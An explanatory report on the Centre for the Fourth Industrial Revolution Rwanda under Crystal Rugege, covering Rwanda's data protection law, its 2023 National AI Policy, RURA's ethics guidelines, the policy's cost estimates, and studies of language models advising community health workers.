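# C4IR Rwanda under Crystal Rugege and Rwanda's National AI Policy

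## What is C4IR Rwanda, and what does Crystal Rugege run?

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda (C4IR Rwanda) is a small policy organisation in Kigali. It works on artificial intelligence (AI) and on data governance, the rules and arrangements for who may collect, share and use data. Rwanda's Ministry of Information Communication Technology and Innovation (MINICT, or the ICT ministry) hosts it in partnership with the World Economic Forum (the Forum). Crystal Rugege set up the centre in 2020 and is its managing director. The centre helped prepare the National AI Policy that Rwanda's Cabinet approved in April 2023.

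The World Economic Forum uses "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the current merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, and for the upheaval this brings to industry and consumption. Its *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022) lists AI and machine learning, the internet of things, robotics, 3D printing, nanotechnology and biotechnology among its examples.

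### The Forum's network

The Forum opened its first centre for these technologies in San Francisco in 2017 and soon added others in Japan and India, according to the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025). By June 2026 the network had 24 centres in 18 countries, all formally independent of the Forum and each with a host in its own country. The hosts in the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) include ministries in Rwanda, Oman and Qatar, a university in South Africa, and the Forum itself in India. Members commit to joint projects and to sharing resources for them. In return they get access to the Forum's experts, guidance and brand, but the listed benefits do not include money from the Forum.

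In *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa* (2024), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, Rugege explained that the Forum leaves its partnership with the centres vague partly so that each can work in a way that suits its country. National priorities decide what each centre works on. The centre in the Indian state of Telangana works on life sciences and one of the Saudi centres on space, while Rwanda chose data and AI. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, told The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, that this choice followed the country's technology strategy and that other new technologies would need data and AI as a foundation.

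The network is built on the idea that countries can reuse policies developed elsewhere instead of starting from scratch, and Rwanda has done so. In an early pilot, the health company Babylon adopted the Forum's guidelines for chatbots, the Chatbots RESET framework, for an AI triage tool in its Rwandan call centres, which handled some 4,000 medical consultations a day. The tool prompted nurses with questions to ask and helped them decide what kind of care a caller needed.

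Evidence that other governments have adopted policies from C4IR Rwanda is harder to find. In 2022, the World Economic Forum promised to share and scale the policies that the centre developed. The Forum's 2026 report describes an AI fellowship programme in which the Rwandan, Malaysian and Emirati centres document national uses of AI and explore joint work on governance. This is an exchange of experience, which falls short of another government adopting a Rwandan framework. None of the report's 13 case studies comes from Rwanda, though the Forum counted Rwanda among the eight countries that supplied case studies for the previous edition.

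### The centre in Kigali

Accounts of the centre's age differ because it began work before its formal launch. The OECD's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR)* (2025) records that the Rwandan government signed the agreement with the Forum at the Davos meeting in January 2020. Rugege started work later that year, and President Paul Kagame presided over the formal launch on 31 March 2022. By then the centre had reviewed a data protection law, begun work on the AI policy and started pilots in health care. The OECD's policy database nevertheless gives 2022 as the starting year.

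Ingabire described the centre at its launch as a "do-tank" rather than a think tank. She meant that it would test rules with companies before they applied nationwide. Her model was Rwanda's draft drone policy, which had allowed the delivery company Zipline to test its service there. In one of its first projects, the centre worked with the start-up Insightiv and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the national health agency, to validate Insightiv's AI system for reading medical scans. In the process, they designed a framework for sharing the data. The centre then planned to offer similar help to 30 start-ups at a health technology hub in Kigali.

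The centre has no power to impose any of this. The OECD classes it as a non-binding initiative and names MINICT as the responsible body. MINICT makes policy for the sector and owns the AI policy, which it developed with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), the regulator that wrote the country's AI ethics guidelines. MINICT's *National AI Policy* (2023) credits the centre with support, alongside the German development programme GIZ FAIR Forward and The Future Society, a non-profit. The centre can review drafts, convene people and run trials, but it cannot penalise a company for ignoring its advice.

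The centre's influence therefore depends on access to the ministry, which it has. The minister who hosts the centre also sits on the Forum's board of trustees and the advisory board of the centres' network, according to the World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire*. Those roles must make cooperation easier, but they also make it hard to see C4IR Rwanda as an outside check on government policy.

The centre's funding is only partly public. The Forum's 2026 report lists ten partners for the centre, including the Gates Foundation, GIZ FAIR Forward, AI Singapore and three Rwandan ministries, but partners are not necessarily funders, and the report gives no budget. Rugege confirmed in 2024 that the Gates Foundation supported a project on AI for community health workers. In October 2025, the centre advertised for a fundraiser for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme to bring AI applications into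 wide use (Great Rwanda Jobs, *Head, Strategic Partnership & Resource Mobilization*, 2025). The fundraiser would seek grants, co-financing and social investment from donors, development banks and companies. This suggests that outside project money is important, at least for the hub. How much the Rwandan state contributes to salaries and running costs is unknown.

The core team is small. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *C4IR Rwanda*, lists six staff, including a head of AI and a strategy lead, and one advisory board member. The staff has probably grown since then through hiring for the hub.

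Rugege told Brookings in October 2024 that hers was the only centre in Africa, which was true if affiliate centres do not count or if South Africa's had lapsed by then. South Africa arranged with the Forum in 2019 to open an affiliate centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a public research body. SAnews' *Affiliate Centre to prepare SA for 4IR* (2019) reported that industry and government would share its costs. CSIR's *Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa* describes an agreement that enabled the centre to join the global network. In 2022 the Forum called Kigali's centre the first in Africa, though its president, Børge Brende, said more narrowly that it was "the first centre to be formally launched in Africa". Even if the South African affiliate is excluded, Rugege's statement has not been true since 2025, because the University of Pretoria now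 hosts a new centre for industry and technology.

### Rugege's route to the job

Rugege began as a software engineer at IBM in Silicon Valley, then earned a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University, studying technology, policy and business. The university hired her in 2009 to set up a campus in Africa. According to Africa Tech Summit's *Crystal Rugege*, she co-wrote the white paper behind a ten-year partnership between Carnegie Mellon and the Rwandan government. She moved to Rwanda in 2011, and the first class of about 22 students arrived in August 2012. By 2024 the campus had nearly 600 graduates from about 30 countries.

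Rugege compares her present work to her time at Carnegie Mellon, where she received a one-page memorandum between the university and the government and everyone expected her to turn it into an institution. The Forum's agreement with Rwanda had similarly little detail. In both cases she had to build an organisation that a foreign parent organisation would recognise and that still served a national plan. Before 2020, she had worked more in software, fundraising and dealing with the Rwandan state than in regulation.

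Rugege's leadership of the centre has been interrupted. In May 2023, just after the Cabinet approved the AI policy, The New Times quoted Joris Cyizere, as acting managing director, explaining the policy. The Forum's profile of the centre lists him as strategy lead under Rugege, who was again speaking as managing director by October 2024.

Rugege probably still runs C4IR Rwanda in late 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Crystal Rugege*, which is undated but has a 2026 copyright line, lists her as managing director. If she had left, the obvious place for her to go would have been the new National AI Agency, which the Cabinet approved in June 2026 to drive AI implementation. But she was not among the three senior officials Kagame appointed to the agency on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agency's new chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, had been director of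 the AI Scaling Hub.

### A first assignment: the data protection law

One of the ICT minister's first requests to the new centre was to review Rwanda's draft data protection law. Officials had been writing it since mid-2019, after the country ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. They could use the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a model. Rugege worried that a law copied from Europe might suit Rwanda badly, because Rwanda's economy and society work quite differently.

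The centre consulted the businesses that the law would affect: banks, telecoms companies, the small firms that make up much of the economy, and cloud providers, many of which are based abroad. Its practical questions included how easily a small firm could comply and what consent means when part of the population cannot use digital services confidently. The centre then compiled the answers for the ministry, aiming for a law that would protect citizens without holding back new businesses.

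Rwanda enacted the law on 13 October 2021, and it came into force two days later. It was fairly strict on small firms. The New Times reported that individuals and companies of all sizes must prove consent, and that all had the same 24 months to comply. Anyone who wants to handle personal data must also register with the data protection office, according to *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* (2026), a briefing by the accounting firm PwC. Neither account describes lighter rules for small businesses.

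The provisions on consent are closer to the centre's concern. According to a legal column in The New Times, people may consent orally, in writing, electronically or by some other clear action. A person who cannot read an online form can therefore still agree or refuse. Companies must also make sure that people understand their rights in a language they know. But the GDPR also accepts oral consent, so Rwanda may simply have adopted this wording with the rest of the European model.

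Rwanda's data protection law requires companies to keep personal data in the country unless they hold a valid registration certificate that allows storage abroad, according to *Data Protection in Rwanda*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Hogan Lovells' *Key features of the new Rwandan data protection law* notes that the law also applies to companies with no office in Rwanda if they process the data of people there. A bank can therefore run its systems on a foreign cloud, but it needs an extra permit and some paperwork.

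The Forum said in 2022 that the centre had played "a leading role" in developing the data protection law. Rugege describes a more modest role, in which the centre reviewed an existing draft, gathered opinions and passed them on. The dates support her account. PwC's *Celebrating International Data Privacy Day* finds that most of the law's principles mirror the GDPR, with a few Rwandan additions such as a right to representation for minors and for people with medical impairments. Those additions are the most likely to reflect local consultation, but without the original draft and the comments on it, no one can trace a particular clause to the centre. The data protection office within the National Cyber Security Authority, not the centre, is responsible for enforcement.

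### From rules to pilots

The law was typical of the centre's first strategy, a three-year plan that began in 2020. The plan was meant to identify the laws, policies and other arrangements Rwanda needed before it could use AI and other data-dependent technologies responsibly. On launch day, Ingabire wrote in *How Rwanda can leverage the Fourth Industrial Revolution to strengthen post-COVID-19 resilience* that the centre had put data governance first, as the base for growth.

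The five-year strategy of 2024 is more ambitious and much more expensive to carry out. It has three priorities, which Rugege set out for Brookings. The top priority is an AI innovation lab to build and test applications of public benefit, mainly in health and agriculture but also in Rwanda's fast-growing conference industry. These trials need data that ministries hold separately, so the centre planned to negotiate data-sharing frameworks with them and prepare usable datasets. This is the Insightiv approach on a larger scale, and a core staff of about six could hardly carry it out without partners.

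The centre also wanted experts to work with the programmers and data scientists whom government programmes were already training. Rugege had met African researchers at Google, Microsoft and universities abroad who wanted to help the places they came from. The centre would create a platform where they could register, mentor people on the continent, and join them in research or in starting companies.

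The remaining priority is to give Africa more say in how the world governs AI. The centre and MINICT hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. Rugege said they held it because she had noticed how few Africans took part in international meetings on AI governance, although the continent will supply much of the world's future workforce.

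## What does the 2023 National AI Policy say, and what did the centre contribute?

The National AI Policy is a five-year plan to spread the use of AI in Rwanda's government and economy. It assigns tasks to public bodies but places no legal duties on companies. The Cabinet approved it on 20 April 2023, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. The ICT ministry had asked for an AI policy a little over three years earlier.

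### Three years of drafting

The request came in the first quarter of 2020, around the time the government signed its agreement with the Forum. *The AI Policy Playbook* (2024) by Anthony, Govender and colleagues, a guide for officials in Africa and Asia, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Most of its authors work for GIZ FAIR Forward, so they know the process first-hand and have some stake in its reputation.

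By their timeline, drafting began in July 2020, consultations ran from September 2020 to June 2021, and a draft was ready in July 2021. Ministries reviewed it in workshops almost a year later, between June and September 2022. The drafters finished the text in October 2022, and Cabinet approved it six months later. FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* describes this pace as common. Several countries took three to four years to write, discuss and adopt an AI strategy, and an outside event often prompted the adoption.

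The ICT ministry and RURA engaged The Future Society to support the work in 2020 and 2021, with GIZ FAIR Forward handling implementation, according to The Future Society's *Presentation of the development of Rwanda's National AI Strategy*. The drafters read other countries' AI strategies for ideas and blind spots, interviewed more than 35 people working on AI in Rwanda, and consulted experts at the OECD and the Forum. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops, and participants answered eight surveys about the ethics guidelines and implementation.

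Only two of the eight workshops brought different kinds of organisations together. In the other six, public bodies checked the draft. The playbook lists ministries, companies and academics as the main participants and does not mention civil society groups, so the consultation covered government much more fully than groups outside it.

### The centre's part in the drafting

Accounts of the centre's role range from supporter to joint leader. The policy credits the Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) and RURA with developing it and lists the centre among three supporters. OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025), a database entry that Rwanda's national contact point supplied, names the same two bodies as responsible. *Artificial Intelligence Background*, a page on MINICT's website, also credits both bodies but lists the policy among the centre's projects, as something the centre was "co-designing".

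The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy* gives the centre more credit, saying it played "a key role". Anthony and colleagues go furthest, naming the centre, MINICT and RURA as joint leaders. They explain that the three agreed to share leadership so that the process would cover both strategy and regulation.

Rugege described the centre's contribution more narrowly, telling Brookings that its "primary role" was to study the economic potential of AI in Rwanda and identify the sectors that would benefit most. The centre and the consulting firm McKinsey developed more than 30 use cases across nine sectors. She thought this made the policy less theoretical and more useful to officials choosing what to adopt and companies choosing where to invest.

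These accounts all describe the centre as playing a substantive part in the work, but none describes it as writing the text. The playbook's claim of joint leadership deserves some weight because GIZ was closely involved and had little reason to exaggerate another organisation's role. The centre probably helped steer the drafting and led the economic analysis, while the ministry and the regulator had the final say.

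Even the economic analysis is hard to trace in the published text. The policy singles out five sectors: health care, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture. It attributes the choice to the consultations and does not mention McKinsey. At the launch, Ingabire named a different set, which allAfrica reported as agriculture, public administration, education, health, manufacturing and financial services.

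The McKinsey work may also have come too late to shape much of the policy. The text was complete in October 2022, and the government's estimate of AI's economic impact in Rwanda was in the press by May 2023. The policy lists a market study to forecast that impact as a future activity, and the McKinsey work may have been an early start on it.

### What the plan contains

The policy's stated vision is for Rwanda to become a global centre for AI research and innovation. It sets out six priority areas. Three are "enablers", the things a country needs before it can use AI. Two are "accelerators", meant to speed up adoption, and one is a "safeguard".

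| Priority area | Group | Recommendations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 4 | 21 |
| Infrastructure and computing capacity | Enabler | 2 | 18 |
| Data strategy | Enabler | 1 | 7 |
| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | 3 | 10 |
| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | 2 | 12 |
| Ethics guidelines | Safeguard | 2 | 7 |

*The National AI Policy*, the public version by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, summarises a longer plan. It lists a lead body for each activity and shows the activity's place in a five-year timetable starting in the 2023/24 budget year. The numbering ends at 73, which is also the total in the playbook, but there are 75 activities because the numbers 49 and 50 are each used twice.

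The policy also proposes two new bodies. A Responsible AI Office inside MINICT would open in the first year, coordinate the other institutions, monitor progress, represent Rwanda in international forums and lead several activities. A Presidential Council on AI, made up of academics and industry leaders, would advise the government and companies. The council appears only in a recommendation, and the public plan includes no activity to set it up, so it has no lead body or date.

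Skills are the largest area of the policy. The skills heading covers 21 of the 75 activities, or 28%, and four of the 14 recommendations. Another ten activities elsewhere involve training, workshops or skills gaps, such as courses for government buyers of AI, which brings the share of activities to about 41%. In a November 2026 article, allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, wrote that roughly 70% of the policy's substance concerns skills, but he did not explain how he arrived at the figure. The public version does not support it, though the longer plan might devote more of its pages or budget to skills.

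### The centre's tasks

The centre is a lead body, alone or with others, for at least 16 of the 75 activities. Its work falls into four groups:

- On data, it has a part in six of the seven activities. They include a public-private taskforce to write frameworks for data sharing, a feasibility study for a sharing platform, purchasing rules that encourage suppliers to share data, and training for the organisations involved. The ministry leads the remaining activity alone. This is probably the programme to make public datasets ready for AI, which the policy places under MINICT.
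- The centre alone is to develop an annual AI readiness index and a framework for measuring how far Rwanda's use of AI has matured.
- In the public sector, the World Economic Forum lists guidelines for buying AI among the centre's responsibilities.
- In the private sector, it leads or shares all six activities meant to attract investment. A taskforce is to choose five National AI Projects with a strong social or economic impact, and trial versions would follow. The centre also has a part in the market study, in step-by-step adoption plans for particular industries, and in workshops where experts demonstrate AI to companies.

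The centre also shares a programme to accredit promising technology companies with MINICT and the ICT Chamber, an industry body. These tasks suit an organisation that had just worked on the data protection law and the use cases, but they are a lot of work for such a small staff. The centre has no tasks under skills, infrastructure or ethics, even though the Forum's network exists to promote responsible use of technology. RURA leads six of the seven ethics activities and MINICT leads the other.

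### RURA's ethics guidelines

RURA's *Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* contain five principles, which Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at MINICT, explained to The New Times in 2024. Beneficence means that an AI system should benefit people, and non-maleficence means that it should not harm them. Autonomy means that people stay in control and the system does not manipulate them. Justice rules out bias and discrimination. Explicability requires openness about how a system works. The first four are standard principles of medical ethics, and philosophers in Europe had already added explicability to adapt the set to AI.

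In The New Times' *Adoption of responsible use of AI*, Muvunyi gave an example of a problem the principles should help detect. A lending system may learn to favour applicants with stable jobs, and so turn away people with irregular work. He said the guidelines help officials audit such a model. The case is realistic in a country where many people work informally, but the principles do not settle it. A bank could argue that stable income predicts repayment, and the principle of "justice" alone does not specify how much unequal treatment is too much.

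The guidelines are not binding. Mugisha points out that the five principles are policy commitments and that Rwanda has no AI law that makes them legal duties. His example is a dealer who imports cars with self-driving hardware that Rwanda has not certified. If a driver switched it on and caused an accident, it is unclear under Rwandan law who would be liable. Companies must still obey general laws, including the data protection law when they handle personal data.

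It is also unclear how easily companies could obtain the guidelines. The policy says they were already published, but a UNESCO specialist quoted in The New Times' *UNESCO's 10 ethics on Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* said they had yet to be published.

The policy relies on persuasion to spread the principles. RURA is to promote the guidelines, run test environments for new AI products, hold a yearly consultation and revise the text every three years. Ministries are to add AI ethics to the duties of their digital offices. The policy measures success by the number of companies and institutions that use the guidelines, which would not show whether anyone was treated more fairly.

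RURA is also supposed to bring other regulators together to discuss rules for their own sectors. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026) are an example of more specific rules. Banks must keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess the impact of high-risk ones before using them, and watch for drift in their models' performance. A supervisor can check whether a bank has done these things much more easily than whether it has followed a general principle.

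### Severe risks from advanced AI

The public version of the policy acknowledges "significant risks" in general terms but does not address severe risks from advanced AI. None of the 75 activities concerns the loss of human control over AI systems, their use in building weapons, or the reporting of serious accidents. The closest activities are RURA's test environments and Rwanda's applications to join international bodies on AI governance.

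This is typical of African policies. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reviewed the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and official statements. They rated Rwanda's strategy medium-high for its attention to safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's were rated higher. But the rating reflects how prominent ethics and risk are in the text, and across the continent the discussion was mostly about near-term problems such as privacy, bias, disinformation and lost jobs. They found little about the concentration of power in a few companies or states, or about the risks of increasingly capable systems.

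Timing partly explains this in Rwanda's case, because the drafters finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their consultations had ended more than a year earlier. Rwanda also develops no frontier models and has urgent needs in health and education. Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources explain some of the neglect, but they argue that dependence on foreign technology is already growing and will be hard to reverse. Their objection applies to Rwanda, whose policy seeks partnerships with global cloud companies but includes no activity to assess the risks of relying on them.

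### The cost and the promised return

The New Times reported in May 2023 that the policy would cost $76.5 million over five years. That averages about $15 million a year, which is modest for a national programme. But when the policy was approved, at least $1.2 million (1.6%) was funded or budgeted, and about $75 million still had to be found.

The government compared this cost with a potential value of $589 million. An October 2023 article on allAfrica attributed the figure to a study by McKinsey with the ICT ministry and put it at 6% of gross domestic product (GDP). The study is probably the same work that Rugege describes as the centre's project with McKinsey.

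The 6% figure looks too high. According to 2023 World Bank figures quoted in the playbook, Rwanda had 13.95 million people and a GDP of $1,010 per person, or about $14.1 billion in total. The $589 million is 4.2% of that. It would be 6% only if GDP were about $9.8 billion, close to its level in 2020. The study may have used an older GDP figure.

The period the $589 million covers is also unclear. The New Times wrote of potential over the next five years. If the sum is a five-year total, it comes to about $118 million a year, or 0.8% of the 2023 economy. CNBC Africa's *WEF 2025* (2025) instead reported a 6% contribution to GDP by 2025.

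The $589 million is an estimate of what AI could be worth if organisations across Rwanda's economy used it, not a forecast of what the policy will achieve. Ingabire said the value would come from new jobs and greater efficiency, and gave examples such as weather forecasts for farmers, the handling of health insurance claims, and tax collection. The $76.5 million is the cost of the policy's activities and doesn't include what ministries and companies would spend to use AI themselves. The two sums therefore don't support the return of nearly eight to one suggested by the October article, which presented the $589 million as following from the $76.5 million investment.

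### Criticism of the policy

UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) calls the policy a comprehensive framework for responsible and inclusive AI. Ndaka's *AI – Ready?* (2024) is more critical. It compares the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda and finds that all three put growth, technology and research ahead of people and institutions. Ndaka writes that the strategies often mention ethics but do not spell out what it would require in practice. She also argues that such general strategies leave large technology companies free to collect African data and decide who profits from it.

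The Rwandan plan supports much of this criticism. Seven of its 75 activities concern ethics, and none of them includes a penalty. Ndaka's complaint about people needs some qualification, since skills are the largest area and one activity is a public campaign to explain the benefits and risks of AI. But the plan treats people mainly as future workers. None of its activities would help someone challenge an AI system's decision or give communities a share of the value of their data.

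Another criticism, made in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, 2024), is that many African governments are adopting AI policies without considering whether they suit local conditions or can be carried out. This applies less to Rwanda than to most of them. Its drafters began by assessing the country's strengths and weaknesses, and the plan has lead bodies, indicators and a budget, which the playbook recommends to other governments, though funding is the weak point.

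Foreign organisations, including GIZ, The Future Society and McKinsey, played a large part in the policy. Ndaka thinks African strategies repeat ideas from richer countries, presented as global standards. Even FAIR Forward warns that outside support can damage a national strategy's legitimacy if people see it as foreign influence, though it does not apply this warning to Rwanda. It advises donors to stay in the background and let national institutions lead.

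Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a University College Dublin researcher who studied how Rwanda and Ghana made their AI policies, calls Rwanda's attitude to the global technology powers "defensive" in UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025). He finds that Rwanda works with partners that let it follow its own policy, while Ghana is more accommodating. He links Rwanda's attitude to the genocide, after which the state came to treat control of data as a matter of national security. His account makes it unlikely that foreign advisers imposed a policy the government did not want. They could still have influenced which problems and solutions the drafters considered, and the policy's ethical principles are clearly borrowed.

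The narrow consultation seems a more serious weakness than the foreign help. FAIR Forward reports from its work on AI policy that companies usually have the staff and money to take part, while civil society groups often have neither. It says an open invitation does not correct this, and recommends paying for these groups to participate from the start. Rwanda's government kept control of its policy, but that did not give farmers, patients or borrowers much say in it.

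## What has been carried out since 2023, and by whom?

Since 2023, Rwanda has made more progress in testing AI applications than in building the institutions the policy proposed. None of the policy's main promises is clearly complete. The best-documented work is a study of using language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT that read and write text) to advise community health workers. The largest institutional change is the National AI Agency, which the policy did not propose. The Cabinet approved the agency on 8 June 2026.

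| Promise | Record to late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Office | No clear sign that it opened | No public evidence |
| Presidential Council on AI | No known members or meetings | No public evidence |
| Readiness index and maturity framework | A framework, but no known annual index | Partly done |
| Data sharing | A data-sharing policy, but too little usable data | Partly done |
| Trials of high-impact projects | Five flagship projects in development | Partly done |
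| Skills and computing capacity | Some investment, with shortages of both | Partly done |

### The missing coordinator

The Responsible AI Office was due to start coordinating the policy in 2023/24. In June 2026, Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, told The New Times that several institutions were doing important work on AI but none had a single mandate to drive it nationally. She probably would not have said this if the office had been coordinating the policy. A few officials may work under the office's name, but the newspaper introduced the agency as Rwanda's first institution dedicated entirely to AI. There is even less evidence of the Presidential Council, which the public plan never scheduled.

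Sources date the readiness framework, one of the centre's own tasks, to either 2022 or 2023. The later year is more likely, because the policy text, finished in October 2022, still listed the framework as future work.

Ingabire counts a data-sharing policy among the government's achievements, but she also names limited access to "AI-ready data" as one of the problems the agency must solve. Even when datasets can be shared, they have to be cleaned and labelled before they are of much use for AI.

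Ingabire said the groundwork had put Rwanda among Africa's leaders in AI readiness. Countries tend to score well in international readiness rankings when they have strategies, data laws and infrastructure, which Rwanda worked on early. A high ranking is weak evidence of how many people use AI systems.

### Language models for health workers

The centre's earlier success in health did not last. In 2023 the centre was still citing Babyl, the Rwandan service that used Babylon's triage tool. Babylon collapsed financially that August, and Babyl appears to have closed with it. This shows the risk of relying on one foreign company for thousands of consultations a day, though not that the triage tool was bad.

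The centre's next large health project was for Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers, who are often the first people a patient sees. They have limited clinical training and follow a fixed series of questions on paper or in a phone app. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* that these questions can miss unusual symptoms. A language model could instead respond to a worker's own description of the case.

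Most health workers would give that description in Kinyarwanda, but language models generally work best in English. The centre therefore worked with Digital Umuganda, a Kigali company that builds speech recognition and translation tools for Kinyarwanda, and with PATH, an international health non-profit.

In the first stage, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues trained 101 health workers in four districts to record questions based on typical cases (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 2026). The workers submitted 7,143 recordings over three weeks, and nurses rejected 1,534 that were incomplete, inaudible or badly structured. That left 5,609 questions, on subjects from malaria to newborn care.

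Software from the local company Digital Umuganda translated the first 2,784 questions into English, and linguists had to correct all but 586 of them. The team then switched to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, for the remaining questions, and the linguists left 2,711 of its translations, about 96%, unchanged. Digital Umuganda's speech recognition still produced the first transcripts.

The researchers then compared five models with Rwandan clinicians. Fourteen general practitioners with two to five years of experience and six senior nurses answered the questions as if a health worker had called for advice. Six doctors with more experience graded a random sample of answers, scoring each out of five on 11 measures, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. After the researchers removed cases on which the graders could not agree, 506 questions remained,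 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

The best models in English were Google's Gemini-2, with an average of 4.56, and GPT-4o, with 4.53. The weakest, the open medical model Meditron-70B, scored 3.99. All five models beat the clinicians on every measure, and Gemini-2 led the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B produced nothing usable. The other four scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians.

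The models' answers were also far cheaper, at less than half a US cent each, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's and $3.80 for a nurse's. The clinicians were probably paid more than usual, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the gap.

Checking the models' advice costs much more. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if every health worker asked one question each working day, having doctors check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the study's grading fee. That is close to the average annual cost of the whole AI policy. Automated grading might be an alternative, and *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares human graders with models on the same Rwandan questions and answers.

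The scores show that the models could write good answers to well-prepared questions, but not that patients would be better off. The graders seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers, and the clinicians fell behind mostly because they left out important information. A doctor on the phone could supply missing details when asked, but the study allowed only one question and one answer. It also didn't test whether health workers would follow the advice. However, the models were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher.

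The study's backers also had an interest in the result. Staff of Digital Umuganda, PATH and the centre helped write the study. The Gates Foundation, which was promoting such tools across Africa, paid for it, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study in Nigerian clinics, gives a more specific reason for caution. Health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after reading a model's feedback. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and academic doctors who later read a subset of the notes preferred the assisted plans. But physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The Rwandan graders judged written answers and, like the academic doctors, did not see a patient.

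### The silent trial

The next stage was a silent trial, in which the AI system analyses real consultations but nobody treating the patient sees its output. This lets researchers compare its decisions with the health worker's without exposing anyone to bad advice. PATH led the trial, and the centre was one of its partners, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025).

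Menon and colleagues planned to record 800 consultations, half in Nyabihu district, where workers used the phone app, and half in Musanze, where they used paper. Software would transcribe each recording and translate it into English. The researchers would remove the health worker's decision from the transcript, then use GPT-4 to generate a decision on whether to refer the patient to a health facility, five possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Panels of three general practitioners would judge both the model's and the worker's referral decisions.

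The trial mainly tested referral decisions because a missed referral can delay treatment for a serious illness, and an unnecessary one sends a patient to a clinic for something the health worker could treat. The researchers assumed that health workers would make the right choice 73.3% of the time, and they designed the trial to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points. They took the 73.3% figure from general practitioners' results in the earlier comparison, so the health workers' true rate could well be lower.

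PATH said the trial would show how popular models perform when prompted in languages such as Kinyarwanda, but the protocol translates everything into English first. The trial also excludes emergencies. Since the model's advice never reaches the health worker, the trial cannot show whether the advice changes treatment or improves patients' health.

Recruitment began in July 2025. PATH promised results for that September, but the protocol gave the end of the year as the date. No results appear to have been published by late 2026, and PATH's page for the wider project, *Large language models for health equity*, lists the protocol but no findings from Rwanda.

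Plans to expand the use of such tools went ahead before any results from Rwandan patients had been published. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting with a pilot in Rwanda. allAfrica reported that the tools would support health workers with diagnosis and help allocate resources. The pilot could provide the missing evidence from Rwandan patients.

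Phones are another obstacle. By December 2024, only 1,500 health workers, about 2.5% of the total, had the app that a language model would be added to.

The project has at least produced a working example of data sharing. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre keeps the full set of questions and answers in a secure system, and researchers apply to C4IR Rwanda for access. Applicants must offer something of fair value in return, so that the people who supplied the data benefit from its use.

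### The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub

The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub is the first of four hubs the Gates Foundation plans in Africa. At the Kigali summit in April 2025, the foundation pledged up to $7.5 million to the Rwanda hub over three years.

By October 2025 the hub's funding had grown to $17.5 million, or about Rwf25 billion, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). Yves Iradukunda, the minister of state for ICT, gave senators the new figure. As late as July 2026, allAfrica was still reporting $7.5 million, probably the original pledge. The Gates Foundation may not be paying all of the larger sum, because allAfrica attributed it in June 2026 to "partners such as" the foundation. The $17.5 million equals about 23% of the AI policy's estimated cost, a large addition to a plan that began almost unfunded.

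The New Times listed five flagship projects:

- a telemedicine service by the Rwandan company Irembo, with AI triage in Kinyarwanda by phone, text message or web
- forecasts of demand for medicines, to help Rwanda Medical Supply avoid shortages
- ultrasound tools that let nurses and midwives with little training estimate the age of a pregnancy and spot high-risk cases
- farming advice by WhatsApp, text message or recorded voice
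- software that marks photographed English and maths tests in the first five years of primary school

Irembo's service would do much of what Babyl did, but with a local operator. The list also resembles the five National AI Projects that a taskforce was to choose under the policy, although neither the ministry nor the newspaper makes that connection.

Iradukunda expected the first applications to be working in 2026. In June, allAfrica still described the hub as supporting their development and named none in routine use. Some may have started since then, but there are no published figures for users, costs or results.

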